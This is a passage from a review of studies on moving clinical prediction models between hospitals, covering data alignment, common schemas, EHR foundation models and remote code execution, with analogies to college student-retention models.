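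The study describes some differences in recording and some real differences between patients, but does not separate the two. At South Shore, 50% of patients who had an electrocardiogram in the first hour were admitted, compared with 19% of those who did not. Orders for a venous blood gas test predicted admission only at the two children's hospitals. In Boston and Los Angeles, where the hospitals treat referrals from a wide area, patients who travelled farther were more likely to be admitted, but distance made no difference at South Shore.

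The borrowed list of variables helps a hospital only if it has its own outcome data to train on, and each hospital in the study had at least 76,000 visits. The list reduces the work of matching equivalent variables by hand, which the researchers found time-consuming. They recommend training at one site first to find out which variables matter, so that the other sites need to match only those. A group of colleges could do the same before spending a year on a full schema.

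### Aligning one measurement at two maternity hospitals

Guedalia, Lipschuetz and colleagues (2021), in *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery*, traced a loss of accuracy to a single variable. They had records of about 100,000 births at one Israeli hospital, A, and about 60,000 at another, B. One model predicts an emergency caesarean from what staff know at admission, and a second adds measurements that staff take during labour.

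Both of A's models worked about as well at B as B's own. B's admission model also transferred well to A, but its labour model had an AUC of 0.77 there, compared with 0.84 for A's own. B's labour model was even less accurate at A than the simpler admission model, so the additional measurements had made its predictions worse.

The researchers traced the cause to fetal head station, which is how far the baby's head has descended, in centimetres above or below a point in the mother's pelvis. Staff estimate it by hand. Staff at A used the whole scale from −3 to +3, while most values at B lay between −2 and +2. B's model was therefore trained on few extreme values, which may be why performance dropped only for that model.

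Guedalia and colleagues compared the distributions of the head station at each stage of cervical dilation and adjusted the values to make them match. This raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.82, recovering about 70% of the loss. The adjustment used no outcomes. The researchers had both sets of records, but two hospitals could probably make the same adjustment by exchanging summary counts of each head station at each dilation.

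The same idea would apply to grades. Suppose first-term grades average 3.2 at the university, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.6 at the college, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A grade of 3.0 is then 0.4 standard deviations below average at the university and 0.5 above average at the college. Gardner and colleagues' schema includes both the grades themselves and a variable of this kind, which compares each student's grades with those of others in the same courses.

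Aligning distributions is right only if they differ because people record things differently. At the same cervical dilation, babies should be in roughly similar positions at both hospitals, so a difference in the spread of recorded positions probably comes from how staff record them. Grades are less clear, because if the college's grades are lower because its students are struggling more, the adjustment removes a real warning sign. Before deciding whether to adjust, the college could compare results on an exam that both institutions use, if there is one.

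The study also shows that another hospital's model can be useful even when the data are imperfectly aligned. At B, A's model had an AUC of 0.86, while local models trained on samples of B's records had AUCs of 0.80 with 5,000 births, 0.82 with 15,000 and 0.83 with 25,000. A small maternity unit would have done better with the large hospital's model than with its own, even though the two hospitals recorded the head station differently.

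### Running one model on many databases

Hospitals can use an existing common schema, the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model. Each institution converts its records once into the same tables and medical codes, and a researcher can then write one program that runs at every site. A research network called Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) maintains tools for this.

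Reps, Williams and colleagues used the network to test five published models that predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation (*Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, 2020). After rewriting the models for the network, they took 60 days to run them on nine databases at five sites in the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. According to earlier research they cite, a published model often waits three years or more for its first test on outside data.

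Standard codes could not fill in data that was missing from the databases. The Dutch database came from general practitioners and had no inpatient strokes, so it had no outcomes to test the models against. The researchers had to leave out the British index of neighbourhood deprivation that one model, Q-Stroke, uses. They also left out blood pressure and cholesterol, which insurance claims seldom include. Where a database lacked smoking status or family history, they assumed that patients had never smoked and had no family history.

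Q-Stroke did worst, with an average AUC of 0.57 among women of all ages, while the other four models averaged between 0.61 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that it may not transfer to the American population, but they tested it without several of its inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how the full model would perform where those inputs are available.

Published models can also be incompletely specified. When a paper did not list the codes that define a condition, Reps and colleagues had to choose their own. Two teams testing the same published model may therefore test slightly different versions of it.

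Institutions that use identical codes can also differ in what they record. Reps and colleagues found that 5.8% of women aged 65 and over at Columbia University's medical centre had a stroke recorded within a year, compared with 1.4% at Stanford. Some of that gap is probably real. But *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of models for health records, reports an average of 118.4 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford. If Stanford's patients more often get treatment elsewhere, its records will miss some of their strokes, and standardising the codes will not recover them.

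*When Validation Fails* (2025) shows that a model can still fail at a new institution when it uses only the variables that both institutions record. The researchers trained a model of systolic blood pressure on one American intensive-care database and tested it on another, using only the variables that both contained. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell from 0.214 at the source to −0.115 at the target. A negative R² means that the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

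The researchers conclude that missing variables were not the main barrier, because a version that filled in missing values did less badly, with an R² of −0.024. That comparison is doubtful because the version with the worse R² had the smaller typical error, 17.3 millimetres of mercury compared with 18.7, which is impossible if both were tested on the same patients. Either way, the model clearly failed at the second database.

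### Models that read records as text

Converting records to standard codes is laborious and still leaves gaps. Several recent projects avoid matching codes by hand by using the codes' text descriptions instead. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), for example, turns each event in a patient's record into a line of text, so that hospitals with different tables and codes can train one model.

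Most of these projects build foundation models, which are large models trained on many records without targeting a particular outcome. A typical one learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. It then turns each patient's history into a list of several hundred numbers, and a hospital trains a simple model to predict outcomes from those numbers. The hospital needs its own outcome data for this step, unlike in direct transfer.

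Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, compared a model that reads descriptions with one that knows only a fixed list of codes. They trained both on records from a children's hospital in Toronto. A language model turns each description, such as the name of a test, into numbers that are similar for descriptions with similar meanings. Test results go in separately, rescaled by the laboratory's own reference range:

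scaled value = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

Laboratory values can be rescaled so that the lower limit of the normal range is 0 and the upper limit is 1. If the normal range for sodium is 135 to 145, a reading of 150 becomes 1.5. Two laboratories with different units or normal ranges then produce comparable numbers.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the same patients and outcomes but replaced the OMOP descriptions with the hospital's own. Only two descriptions appeared in both sets. Across 74 prediction tasks, the average AUC was 0.884 with the familiar OMOP descriptions and 0.848 with the hospital's. A model trained on the hospital's descriptions from the start reached 0.873. The model with a fixed list of codes could not run on them.

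They then moved both models to a Boston hospital that treats adults, and trained the final prediction step on Boston's outcomes. The average AUC across 36 tasks was 0.823 for the model that reads descriptions, 0.810 for the one with fixed codes, and 0.848 for a model trained in Boston. Both hospitals had converted their records to OMOP, yet the fixed-code model had to discard 69% of Boston's events. Its codes combine the type of event with details such as the range of a test result, so it may have no code for an event even when it has codes for other results of the same test.

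Using the meaning of the descriptions raised the AUC in Boston by only about 0.011, from 0.812 when the researchers assigned each description a random list of numbers. The model was still 0.025 behind the one trained in Boston, and some of that gap must come from moving a model from children to adults.

General language models may be enough for this work. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) replaced medical codes with plain descriptions and gave the text to general-purpose models. The models did about as well as CLMBR-T-Base, a foundation model trained on Stanford's health records.

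Using text descriptions helps when institutions code the same thing differently, but not when they use the same words for different things. A model that reads course titles could match "MATH 1010, College Algebra" at the university with "MAT 171, College Algebra" at the college, but the titles would not show that one course is much harder. None of these studies used student records.

### Foundation models at unfamiliar hospitals

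Results are mixed when models are used at hospitals that did not train them. In *FoMoH*, a model trained at Stanford and moved to Columbia did consistently worse than the same type of model trained at Columbia. It also did worse than conventional models built for each task, even though the researchers trained its final step on Columbia's outcomes. They suggest that differences in recording, coding and clinical work may limit how well such models transfer.

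Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, had more success with CLMBR-T-Base at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They predicted how long patients would stay, using 81,371 admissions. The model recognises the 26,249 most frequent codes at Stanford. When an Italian code was not among them, the researchers looked for an equivalent code or a more general one up to three steps away. This covered 98% of diagnoses, 75% of procedures and 69% of laboratory tests, but only 36% of drugs.

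The best model that used CLMBR-T-Base explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay. The best model built on simple counts of each code explained 68.5%, and a model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions explained 50%. Within departments, the CLMBR-T-Base model did better than the count model in surgery but slightly worse in rehabilitation (33% against 36%) and oncology (16% against 17%). With about 65,000 local admissions to train each model, a gain of two percentage points is small for the work of converting the data.

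The comparison may also favour the foundation model. For patients with earlier admissions, the counts included only codes that remained after conversion to Stanford's list. A local model that didn't rely on that list could have used all the hospital's codes, including those for drugs lost in the conversion.

Foundation models seem more useful to hospitals with little data of their own. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) tested an intensive-care model on several outside datasets. Its average AUC was about 0.65 without changes, and the AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.25 after further training on local records. On all but one dataset, the model further trained on only 30% of the local data beat models of the same type trained from scratch on all of it. That baseline is weak, because a large model with no prior training needs a lot of data, and a hospital with few records would more sensibly start with logistic regression.

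*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* used a more demanding baseline, gradient-boosted trees trained on all of a hospital's labelled cases. After further training on the hospital's own records, the shared foundation model needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match the trees. The further training doesn't require outcome labels, but it does require many local records, so a hospital that has just opened could not do it.

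Training a model on another hospital's outcomes sometimes works nearly as well as training it on local ones. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports tests of a New York University (NYU) language model on predicting readmission for Boston patients. Fine-tuning the model on Boston's cases gave an AUC only 1.2% higher than fine-tuning it on NYU's. With a general-purpose model of the same size, fine-tuning on NYU's cases gave an AUC 2.5% higher than fine-tuning on Boston's, probably because NYU had more cases.

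### Sending code instead of a model

An institution can also avoid matching records by inviting others to write a program for its data as they are. Concordia University Wisconsin used this arrangement, called remote data science, in the project of Fields and colleagues. One researcher each from Concordia, Marquette University and Georgetown University wrote a retention model.

Concordia put its mock data, the invented student records, on a server open to all three. It kept the real records on a second server with no direct connection to the internet. Before any code ran there, a Concordia employee checked it for malicious instructions, outputs that would reveal individuals, and technical errors. The researchers then used the results to revise and resubmit their models.

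The mock data showed the researchers which columns existed and which values were valid, so nobody had to convert anything to a common schema. But it could not show how people had filled in the columns. If a blank in the column for a support programme means "not eligible" for some students and "did not attend" for others, the researchers have to learn that from somebody at the institution. Most of the practical problems in the project came from software versions, which sometimes differed between the researchers' computers and the server.

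The real data covered 720 students who entered in 2021, of whom 192 left. The three models performed almost identically, with an average F1 score across leavers and stayers of 0.690 to 0.695. The test set was a fifth of the records and contained about 38 leavers. Each model found only 37% to 42% of them, or about 15 students. With so few leavers, the small differences between the models don't show which is better.

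Fields and colleagues attribute the low figure to the imbalance between leavers and stayers and expect that adding artificial leavers to the training data would help. A lower threshold might be enough, but they report no AUC, so it is unclear how well the models ranked students.

The study demonstrates remote access but does not test transfer, because all the records came from one university and Concordia ran every model on the same students. The method would suit a college that has records but no analysts, since outsiders would write its local model. It would not help a college without data on past outcomes.

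Fields and colleagues present their method as an alternative to federated learning. Their comparison with earlier work wrongly labels Gardner and colleagues' study as federated, though Gardner and colleagues expressly ruled out any joint training. The comparison also lists predictions for individual students as something the four universities shared, but they shared only finished weights.

The researchers plan to extend the method to several institutions that each contribute private data. One program would then have to run on every institution's records, and the columns would have to match again. The group could agree on a common schema, or write a separate conversion program for each institution and have that institution's staff check the result.
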